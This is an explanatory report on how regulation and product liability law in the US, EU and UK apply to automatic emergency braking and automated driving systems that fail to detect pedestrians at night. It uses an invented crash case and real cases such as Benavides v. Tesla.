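
The rules for automated driving give more weight to the manufacturer's own evidence. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision. The manufacturer must have a strategy, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, and the approval authority assesses that strategy. This requirement addresses darkness much more directly than a fixed braking test does. But Regulation 157 applies only to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned,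 so it covers few of the night-time encounters that matter most.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. Its draft combines a safety case, track and road tests, reporting after sale, and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. Under the draft, a company seeking approval for night use would have to include darkness in the system's operational design domain and defend the claim that the system can operate safely in the dark.

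The EU already has a similar rule for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Its indicative limit for acceptable risk is one death per ten million hours of operation. By the same arithmetic as before, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. If the claim covered night driving separately, all of those hours would have to be at night. No company can do that before launch, so approval has to rest partly on argument, simulation and data on less serious incidents.

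### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training and test data for high-risk AI systems to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the setting in which the system will be used. A daytime dataset for a system meant to work at night would be hard to defend under that rule.

Article 10 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars, however. The Act leaves vehicles under existing type-approval laws and requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. Until the Commission does so, carmakers have no duty under the Act to show that their training data include enough night driving.

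Other camera systems are more likely to count as high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, which would probably cover a camera that holds a signal at red while someone is still crossing. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a street at night, would probably count too. The high-risk rules also cover some AI in products that need outside certification under other EU laws, such as a medical device that monitors patients for falls in a dark ward.

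None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

### Designing for the dummy

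If a test is fixed, manufacturers know exactly what they need to pass. When the dummy always has the same build and clothes, engineers can collect thousands of images of it and tune the detector until it never fails. The car could then stop for the dummy every time but do little better than before with people. Kidd and Spivey suspect something like this in the SUVs that did not respond to reflective strips.

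Standard 127 keeps manufacturers from preparing for only one speed or one kind of road, because many of its test conditions are ranges and NHTSA may pick any value within them. The car must cope with any test speed in the range, any phase of the moon and up to two lane lines of any colour. Zoox, a maker of driverless taxis, asked for standard white and yellow lines, but NHTSA kept the lane-marking rule because real roads have faded, missing and unusual markings. The standard also requires the system to work at up to 73 km/h, above the highest speed at which NHTSA tests it with a dummy.

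But NHTSA cannot choose the dummy's appearance, which the standard specifies in detail. Its argument about lane markings seems at least as strong for clothing, which varies more than paint and affects braking more. The main objection is legal, since US safety standards must be stated in objective terms, and "any clothing" would invite disputes over every failed test. A published list of, say, a dozen outfits would be objective, and manufacturers still wouldn't know which ones NHTSA would use.

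Random testing would not cost NHTSA much. If the agency tested each model with three outfits chosen at random from twelve, a manufacturer that ignored one of the twelve would have a 25% chance of being caught, and one that ignored four would have a 75% chance. Manufacturers would bear most of the expense, because they would have to prepare for all twelve.

Tuning a system to the test dummy does less harm if the dummy resembles the people who get killed. An adult in ordinary clothes on an unlit road is a common victim, and a car that reliably stopped for that person would be a great improvement on the Accord or Malibu that AAA tested. The risk is greatest for people who look least like the dummy at night, such as children, wheelchair users and road workers in reflective strips.

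## When is a night-time weakness a product defect?

In many US states, a car's poor night vision is a defect if the manufacturer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. In the EU, it is a defect if the car is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. No court seems to have applied either test to automatic braking in the dark in a published ruling, so lawyers have to reason from general rules and from cases about other equipment.

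### How product liability works

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the company was careless. A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective, so in principle a careful company can still lose. The injured person need not have bought the product, so a pedestrian can sue the maker of the car that hit her.

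A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a cracked camera lens, whereas a design defect is a fault in the design that every unit shares. A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. A detector that misses people at night does so in every car that runs it, so the weakness lies in the design. In a case about Tesla's Autopilot, the court dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim before trial but let the jury decide the design claim, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article by defence lawyers.

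An invented case shows how the tests work. A family car is travelling at 60 km/h on an unlit road with its low beams on. Its pedestrian AEB relies on a camera and a detector trained mostly on daytime images. A woman in a dark coat crosses from the right. The driver notices her too late, the system never detects her, and the car hits her at 60 km/h and kills her. Her family sues the manufacturer.

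### The risk-utility test

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises US case law in its Restatements. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The family's experts must show that the manufacturer could have used the alternative when it sold the car, but the family does not have to build it. A Restatement becomes law only where a state's courts adopt it, and some have refused.

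Suppose the family's expert proposes an extra sensor that costs $150 per car. The manufacturer sold a million of these cars, so the sensor would have cost $150 million in total. The family's expert estimates that it would prevent 30 deaths over the cars' lifetimes, and the manufacturer's expert estimates five.

US agencies compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million as the current figure.

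| Deaths prevented | Value | Cost of the sensor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $426 million | $150 million | +$276 million |
| 5 | $71 million | $150 million | −$79 million |

The sensor's benefits equal its cost if it prevents about 10.6 deaths. With future benefits discounted by 3% a year and the deaths spread evenly over 15 years, the figure rises to about 13. The department values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death, so without discounting, a sensor that prevented five deaths and a little over 50 serious injuries would also roughly break even.

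The lawsuit may therefore depend on which expert is right about the number of deaths. About 5,600 pedestrians died in the dark on US roads in 2023, when the country had roughly 285 million registered vehicles. That is about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles, or 300 over 15 years. To prevent 30 deaths, the sensor would have to prevent one in ten of them. This seems plausible for a sensor that works in the dark, since the US studies described earlier found that pedestrian AEB prevented between 9% and about a quarter of the relevant crashes. But the 30 would have to be in addition to the deaths the camera already prevents, and any deaths caused by extra false braking would count against the sensor.

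The family would do better to propose a cheaper alternative. If collecting and labelling night images, retraining the detector and retesting it cost $5 million, that would be $5 per car across a million cars. The retraining would be worthwhile if it prevented a single death.

Jurors do not have to do these calculations. The department's figure is meant for judging regulations and does not bind a court. A jury can also weigh other things, such as the car's price and how well buyers understand the danger. The calculation is still useful because it shows which facts matter most.

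### What consumers expect

Under the older test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California uses both tests. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction vehicle, its Supreme Court gave claimants two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product fell short of ordinary consumers' safety expectations in a foreseeable use, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

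The second route gives the family a large advantage. Under section 2(b), the family would need an expert to show that a better detector was feasible. In California, the manufacturer would have to justify its choice of detector, and the manufacturer, not the family, has the training data and test results.

The same court narrowed the first route in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver had injured her ankles when a wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a collision and pushed the floor into her feet. The court held that jurors can rely on consumer expectations only if they know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Few people know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision, so such cases need the risk-utility test.

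The family could argue that pedestrian braking is much easier to judge than a wheel assembly, because everybody understands what braking for a person means. The manufacturer would reply that no ordinary driver knows how far ahead a camera should detect a person in a dark coat with low-beam headlights. The manufacturer probably has the better argument in California, because even good systems sometimes fail in these conditions. A complete failure to react in daylight would be easier to judge without experts.

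Other states give consumer expectations more weight. Florida's Supreme Court rejected the Restatement's requirement of an alternative design in a 2015 asbestos case. The same braking system could therefore be defective in one state and not in another.

### An aid that works only by day

The manufacturer can also argue that its system did the woman no harm. Without pedestrian AEB, the same driver would have hit her at the same speed, and the system saves lives by day. If courts hold companies liable for an aid that works only in some conditions, companies may delay selling it until it works in all conditions, and more people will die by day in the meantime.

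Crash records give this argument some support. If drivers relied on the system and paid less attention in the dark, cars with it should hit more pedestrians on unlit roads than cars without it. Cicchino found no difference, though her sample included few such crashes.

The family would answer that a car with no braking aid is the wrong comparison. Section 2(b) compares a product with a reasonable alternative design. US courts have long held carmakers responsible for failing to protect people in crashes the car did not cause. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering column into the driver's head, and a federal appeals court allowed him to sue over the column's design. Few jurors would excuse a seat belt that held only by day, even though its wearer would be no worse off at night than with no belt.

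Leaving out the system may not protect a manufacturer either. In *Varela v. FCA*, the Arizona Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over a Jeep that had no automatic braking. *As We Approach our Autonomous Future*, a Marquette University Law School post about an earlier ruling in that case, suggests that juries may come to see conventional cars as defective if automated vehicles prove much safer.

The family's argument seems stronger when the fix is cheap. A company that can improve its night detection for $5 a car has little reason to withdraw the feature instead. The manufacturer's warning deserves more weight if the only fix is an expensive sensor, because the company might then drop pedestrian braking from its cheapest cars, at least where no law requires it.

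### When the system is driving

The maker of a system that drives the car cannot argue that the system left night driving no worse. If a driverless taxi hits the woman, there is no inattentive human driver whose mistake the system failed to correct, and the taxi's failure to detect her is part of how it drives.

Systems that drive under human supervision, such as Tesla's Autopilot, fall in between. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a Model S with Autopilot went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 100 km/h in April 2019. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible.

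Before the trial, the judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective because drivers could switch it on where it was not designed to work, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The crash happened on a two-lane surface street, outside the system's operational design domain. The claimants also argued that the design was defective because Autopilot did not monitor the driver's attention well enough, according to WSHB. The jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on the driver, Marquette University Law School reports.

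The theory about the operational design domain would also apply to driving in the dark, for example if a system drives at 100 km/h on an unlit road but cannot stop within the distance at which it reliably detects people. The automatic speed limit described earlier would be a reasonable alternative design, and it needs no new parts.

A company might argue that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, as Waymo's do. This could influence a jury, but the risk-utility test compares one design with another. An alternative design could have the same cars drive more slowly on unlit roads and keep most of their safety benefit.

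Other courts may follow the Benavides ruling but don't have to, and it concerned the type of road rather than the lighting. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The case then went to a federal appeals court, where three state attorneys general asked for a reversal in July, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

### Would a safer design have saved her?

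Even if the design was defective, the family has to prove that a safer one would have prevented the woman's death. A car braking fully from 60 km/h needs about 14 m to stop, plus another 8 m if the system takes half a second to react. Whether she would have survived therefore depends on how far away she was when the safer system would have recognised that she was walking into the car's path.

| Distance at recognition | Result |
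|---|---|
| 40 m | stops about 17 m short of her |
| 25 m | stops about 2.5 m short of her |
| 20 m | hits her at 25 km/h |
| 15 m | hits her at 44 km/h |
| 8 m | hits her at 60 km/h |

If the car had detected her at 20 m, it would still have hit her, but she would probably have survived. If she had stepped out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, the car could not have slowed by more than a few kilometres per hour before hitting her, whatever sensors it had.

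In a US civil case, the family has to show that its account is more likely true than not. Its experts might recreate the crash with a dummy in a similar coat on an equally dark road. If a car with the alternative design avoids the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, the family has evidence of a 60% chance that the design would have saved her, and in most states it can recover full damages. If the car avoids the dummy in only eight runs, the family usually recovers nothing.

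If the car saved its camera images, engineers can run them through a detector retrained on night images and see whether it finds the woman. If it finds her at 40 m, the manufacturer will find it hard to deny that better training would have helped. Replaying the images cannot show what a lidar would have detected, because the car did not have one.

Retraining, the cheapest alternative design, may be the hardest to connect to a particular death. If the woman appeared only as a black patch in the image until the last moment, retraining would not have saved her. An extra sensor might have, but her family would then have to justify its higher price. The family's lawyers might therefore propose both designs and rely on whichever one the evidence supports.

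Detecting a pedestrian is also not enough to prevent a collision. In 2018 an Uber test car with radar and lidar killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly.

### Federal standards and preemption

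Meeting federal safety standards does not by itself protect a carmaker from a lawsuit. NHTSA writes those standards under the Safety Act, which has a savings clause. Under that clause, complying with a standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims.

A lawsuit can still fail if it conflicts with federal law, which overrides state law. This is called preemption, and it can apply to the duties that state courts enforce in injury cases. Two US Supreme Court decisions about seat equipment show the limits of preemption.

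In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the driver of a 1987 Accord argued that her car should have had an airbag. The federal standard at the time let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, because the government wanted a mix of systems and a gradual introduction. The court ruled by five votes to four that a state-law duty to fit airbags would obstruct that plan, despite the savings clause.

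*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a passenger who died wearing a lap belt without a shoulder strap. The standard allowed either type of belt in her seat, but the court let the lawsuit proceed because the government had been concerned mainly about cost and had no special interest in keeping both types in use.

In *Varela*, the court applied these principles to automatic braking. Melissa Varela's car was stopped in 2015 when a 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokee without automatic braking hit it at high speed, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter. The system was standard on the two most expensive versions of the Jeep and optional on the version that hit her. Her lawyer said it cost carmakers about $100, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

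In *Varela v. FCA US LLC*, the manufacturer, then called Fiat Chrysler, argued that NHTSA had deliberately left automatic braking unregulated to give companies freedom to innovate. Justice Montgomery (2022), writing for the Arizona Supreme Court, rejected this argument. NHTSA's ratings programme informs buyers and encourages carmakers to improve, but does not set standards. Its guidance on automated vehicles even encouraged states to review their liability rules. The court found no clear federal policy in the record that conflicted with the lawsuit.

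The ruling allowed Varela's claim to go ahead but did not decide whether the Jeep was defective. It binds only Arizona's courts, and another panel of judges in the state had reached the opposite conclusion in 2019.

NHTSA now has a standard that covers darkness, FMVSS No. 127, but carmakers do not have to meet it until 2029 at the earliest. A manufacturer sued before then could argue, following *Geier*, that NHTSA deliberately gave the industry time and that a verdict would take that time away. This is a better argument than Fiat Chrysler had, because NHTSA has now set a date and given reasons for it. But setting a deadline for every model is different from having a policy of keeping less capable systems on the road until then. NHTSA also usually states that its rules set a minimum and are not meant to displace stricter duties under state law. The family therefore seems more likely to win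 this point.

Once the standard applies, it will be easy to argue that a car that fails the standard's tests in the dark is defective, because the Restatement treats a breach of a safety standard as a defect with respect to the risks the standard addresses. Passing will help the manufacturer but won't prove that the car has no defect, especially if the victim was a child, because the tests in the dark don't use a child dummy.

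Some states give compliance more weight. By law, courts in Texas and Florida presume that a product was not defective if it met a federal standard that covered the risk in question. Until Standard 127 applies, no federal standard covers pedestrian braking at night. Similarly, Fiat Chrysler's statement that the Jeep met every federal standard was weak evidence because none of those standards required automatic braking.

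### Industry custom

A manufacturer may also point out that its competitors' cars did no better. US courts treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as a complete defence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices.

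This was not a product liability case, but the same reasoning would apply to night braking. In 2019 a carmaker could have pointed out that all four models in AAA's night tests failed every run. Widespread failure suggests the problem was hard, but it may also mean the whole industry had given it too little attention. This argument from industry custom was much weaker by 2025, because the Toyota Camry stopped in every night run. The family could also cite the Camry as evidence that a safer design was feasible, although its price alone does not show what the better night braking cost.

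### The new EU directive

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. A car is placed on the market when the manufacturer or importer first supplies that individual car in the EU, not when the model goes on sale. If the car in the invented case was first supplied in November 2026, the old rules apply even if the crash happens in 2030.

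Software is now explicitly a product, whether the maker installs it in a car or supplies it through the cloud. If the detector itself was defective and the carmaker bought it from another company, the family can claim the full amount from either company. The family does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, how the maker presents it, its foreseeable uses, the relevant safety rules and any recall. Driving at night is a foreseeable use of a car. The family does not have to propose an alternative design, although evidence of one would help. They could not win merely by pointing to the Camry, because a better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect.

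Under EU law, if a product's "very purpose" is to prevent damage, a court deciding whether it is defective must take into account any failure to do so. The recitals, which explain the law's articles, give the example of a smoke alarm. An alarm that fails to sound may leave a family no worse off than if it had no alarm, but the failure still counts towards a finding that the alarm was defective. The same rule bears directly on the argument that an aid that works only by day makes the night no more dangerous.

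Pedestrian AEB fits this description well because its only purpose is to prevent collisions. Software and components can be products too, which weakens any argument by the manufacturer that the product is the car, whose purpose is transport. The manufacturer has a better argument that nobody is entitled to expect perfect detection in the dark. Under this factor, a failure is relevant to whether the system is defective, but not every failure is a defect.

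UN Regulation No. 152, the legal minimum, tests pedestrian braking only in daylight, so it gives a claimant little help in showing that a night-time weakness is a defect. However, passing those tests does not prove that the car is as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

### Evidence and presumptions

Proving a defect in a trained model requires information that the manufacturer holds. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The family could request the model's detection rate in the dark, the share of night images in its training data and the results of track tests. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see the documents. It can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form.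 This would be a large change in countries where claimants have had little access to a company's files.

The court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Failing to detect a pedestrian at noon might qualify as an obvious malfunction, but failing to detect one on an unlit road probably would not, because many working systems also miss people there.

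A further presumption is likely to matter more for machine learning. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system works to prove this difficulty. This standard is considerably lower than the high degree of probability that ordinary rules in many EU countries require.

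Suppose the same model misses a dark-coated dummy in seven of ten night runs on a test track, and a comparable car misses it in one. The family could probably show that a defect is likely without explaining why the detector fails. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the woman stepped out too late for any system to stop the car in time.

According to the recitals, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If a million cars share a detector, a first successful claim could make many later ones easier.

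### Known weaknesses and missing updates

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge does not matter. This defence is very unlikely to succeed for failures in darkness, because AAA's 2019 tests had already shown production cars failing at night, and any carmaker can test its own cars on a dark road.

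The defence is slightly more plausible for the failure with reflective strips, which Kidd and Spivey reported in 2025. But it applies only if the company could not have discovered the defect, and testing with a dummy in reflective strips requires no scientific advance. Nor does it help a company that knew about the weakness but had no affordable way to fix it. Such a company would have to argue that the public was not entitled to expect more.

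Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including an update. Suppose a car detects 90% of pedestrians on a dark test track when new, and an update trained mainly on daytime motorway footage lowers the rate to 70%. The manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the car was not defective when it left the factory.

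The same exception covers a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". It is less clear whether this would force a manufacturer to improve a detector that was always weak at night. "Maintain" suggests preserving the original safety level, and the recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cyberattacks and state that the directive does not create a duty to provide updates. But such a detector may already have been defective when the company sold it, in which case the family does not need the rule on updates.

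Releasing a better night detector does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a company has one less reason to delay the update.

Claims under the directive generally expire ten years after the individual product reached the market. A substantial modification restarts the period, but an ordinary update does not. Retraining the detector to do the same job better would probably not count as substantial, whereas turning a braking aid into a system that drives the car might. The average car on EU roads is about 12 years old, which means many cars will still be in use after the right to claim expires.

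### Which EU countries have adopted it

The EU's product liability directive requires each member state to pass its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law-firm update, counted only three countries, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, that had finished by late summer. Twelve others had drafts, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. France was still at an early stage, and Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no known public progress.

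Germany's Bundestag scheduled its vote on the new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German rules cover software and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

Sweden's law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late. A parliamentary committee backed it in November (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

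These delays could matter to the family. Under EU law, a private person generally cannot sue a company by relying on a directive that the country has not put into national law. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the family might be able to claim against the government for the delay, but both routes are harder than suing under a law already in place.

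National laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetically engineered products. Finland's and Sweden's proposals may make the presumption for complex cases easier for claimants to use. The directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that rule, so the EU's top court may have to decide whether they can.

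The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old rules. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and claimants do not have to prove an alternative design. The Act covers a car and its built-in software, but it is uncertain whether it covers software sold separately, and it has none of the new directive's presumptions. Northern Ireland must implement the new directive by the EU deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so the same braking system could face different rules in Belfast and London. For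 a car that legally drives itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 lets an injured person claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

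## Do warnings or an inattentive driver shield the manufacturer?

Under US law, neither a warning nor an inattentive driver fully shields the manufacturer. A warning in the manual does not excuse a design that the manufacturer could reasonably have made safer. An inattentive driver usually reduces the manufacturer's share of the damages but does not remove it.

### Warnings about the dark

Toyota's manuals warn that the car may fail to detect pedestrians in the dark, for example at night or in a tunnel, and Honda's contain a similar caution. In AAA's night tests, the Camry stopped for the dummy in all five runs and the Accord in only two, a difference no one could have predicted from reading both manuals.

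Tesla's warnings are broader. According to the manual for its 2019 Model S, cruise control can detect pedestrians, but drivers should "never depend on" it to slow the car for pedestrians. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) reproduces 16 excerpts from that manual, and none of them mentions darkness. Such general wording covers almost any failure, which is useful for the company's legal defense, but drivers can't tell from it when the risk is highest.

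### The duty to warn

Under section 2(c) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. A manufacturer need not warn of obvious dangers. Most people know that pedestrians are harder to see at night, but far fewer know that a car that brakes for them in daylight may not do so after dark, so the manufacturer probably needs to warn of this weakness.

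According to the Restatement's official comments, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a man was hurt when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he mounted it on a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre warned against doing this. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, whose competitors were already using a safer design.

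The same reasoning would help the family in the invented case of the woman in the dark coat. If retraining the detector costs $5 per car, a warning in the manual is a poor substitute for retraining. But if the only remedy is a sensor that costs more than it is worth, the design may be acceptable, and the case then depends on the warning.

Some courts have followed an older rule that a product is not defective if it is safe for people who obey its warning. That rule favours manufacturers, but it is poorly suited to this weakness, because the only way to obey a warning that the car may miss pedestrians is to drive as if it had no pedestrian braking at all.

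### Whom a warning can reach

A warning in the manual can protect a pedestrian only by changing what the driver does, because she never sees the manual, did not choose the car, and cannot tell from the kerb whether its automatic braking works in the dark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of drivers read the relevant page, half of those readers remember it a year later, and a fifth of those who remember it slow down on dark roads as a result. The warning then changes how 3% of drivers drive.

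A pedestrian hit by the car can still sue over a poor warning to the driver. Judge Beth Bloom notes in the Florida order that the state's courts regularly allow such claims by people who never used the product. But they usually reject the claim if the user didn't read the warning, since better wording would not have changed what he did. The pedestrian could therefore lose this claim because of the driver's inattention to the warning, but her claim about the design does not depend on whether he read it.

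### Manual, alert or refusal

A manufacturer that knows its system performs poorly in the dark can describe the limit in the manual, show an alert at dusk, or program the system not to engage at night.

| Measure | What it requires of the driver | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the manual | Read it and remember it | Few people do |
| Alert at dusk | Notice it and drive differently | It appears every evening, so drivers stop noticing |
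| Refusal to engage | Drive without the system | Owners lose the feature at night |

An alert at dusk reaches the driver at the right time, but it would also have to state that the car may not brake for people in the dark and that someone could die. Tesla's on-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom found these closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention what could happen if drivers disobeyed. A dusk message that only asked drivers to stay alert would have the same flaw.

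Preventing automated steering from engaging at night makes sense because the driver then has to steer and is more likely to watch the road. Switching off pedestrian AEB at night, however, would protect nobody. There is also a case for keeping automated steering available, since a tired driver on an empty motorway at night may be safer with it than without it.

### Limits that the software does not enforce

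A written limit on where a system may be used can hurt the manufacturer in court if the software doesn't enforce it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Key Largo case described earlier, the manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to "highways and limited-access roads". But the software let the driver, George McGee, use it on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little street lighting, where people often walked and cars often stopped at the roadside.

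Bloom let the jury treat this mismatch as a design defect, partly because the claimants had evidence that the mismatch encouraged drivers to rely on Autopilot where Tesla knew the system was unlikely to work. The manual supported the claimants' case because it showed that Tesla had identified the limit.

Tesla argued that Autopilot only assists the driver, who decides where to use it, and that this was consistent with industry guidance at the time. The claimants pointed to General Motors' Super Cruise, which did not work outside its operational design domain. They also cited a 2017 recommendation from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, argues that such restrictions were not industry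 custom in 2019 and that ordinary buyers did not expect them. That may be true, but a single competitor is enough to show that a restriction was feasible, and feasibility matters more than custom or buyers' expectations under the risk-utility test.

The claimants' argument would be stronger for a system whose manual limited it to daylight but whose software let drivers use it at night, because a car can detect darkness with only a light sensor but needs a map to identify the type of road it is on.

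A manufacturer that left its system's limits out of the manual could face a claim that it failed to warn drivers, and its own test results might still show that it knew about them.

### Advertising that contradicts the manual

Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk predicted that by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe.

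There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he testified that Musk's statements did not affect his purchase. The statements still mattered because Tesla had argued that the danger was obvious, which is judged by what a reasonable person would have understood. Tesla's own survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself, or 7%, which would be 70,000 people among a million owners.

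A pedestrian can use advertising only as evidence about the design or the warnings. Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla told them.

People who used the car are in a better position. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a crash in February 2023, when a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine on a Californian motorway at about 4 am, killing the car's driver and badly injuring his brother. In May 2025 the judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. According to Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026), the case settled before a jury could consider Musk's marketing claims.

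Buyers have also brought a class action over Tesla's claims about self-driving. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla wants an appeals court to break up the class, arguing that there is no proof every member saw the statement on its website.

### Comparative fault

Most US states use comparative fault, which means that a jury divides responsibility among everyone who contributed to an injury. Suppose the damages for the woman in the dark coat are $10 million, and the jury puts 50% of the fault on the driver, 30% on the manufacturer and 20% on her for crossing carelessly. Her family loses the 20%. What the manufacturer owes depends on where the crash happened:

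- **Several liability:** each party pays only its own share, so the manufacturer owes $3 million. If the driver has $100,000 of insurance and no other assets, the family collects $3.1 million in all.
- **Joint and several liability:** the family can collect the full $8 million from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover $5 million from the driver.
- **The new EU directive:** another person's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, though her own fault may. The manufacturer would again owe up to $8 million.

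In many states, including Florida since 2023, a person who was more than half responsible for her own injury can recover no damages. A few states bar negligence claims by anyone who was even slightly at fault.

A driver's carelessness removes the manufacturer's liability altogether only if it was the sole legal cause, for example because nobody could have foreseen it. It is hard to argue that carelessness was unforeseeable in a case about automatic emergency braking (AEB), since inattentive drivers are the reason for having it.

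### Benavides v. Tesla

As McGee reached down for a phone he had dropped, his car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, so darkness does not explain the night-time crash. The car sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A visual alert had appeared 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 m away. The car was travelling at 100 km/h and needed about 40 m of hard braking to stop, so McGee would have had to react within about a quarter of a second to stop in time.

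The driver's conduct was clearly bad. Autopilot would have kept to 45 mph (72 km/h) on that road, but he overrode it with the accelerator. In three months of ownership, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the last trip it had already locked him out once, and he was one chime away from a second lockout.

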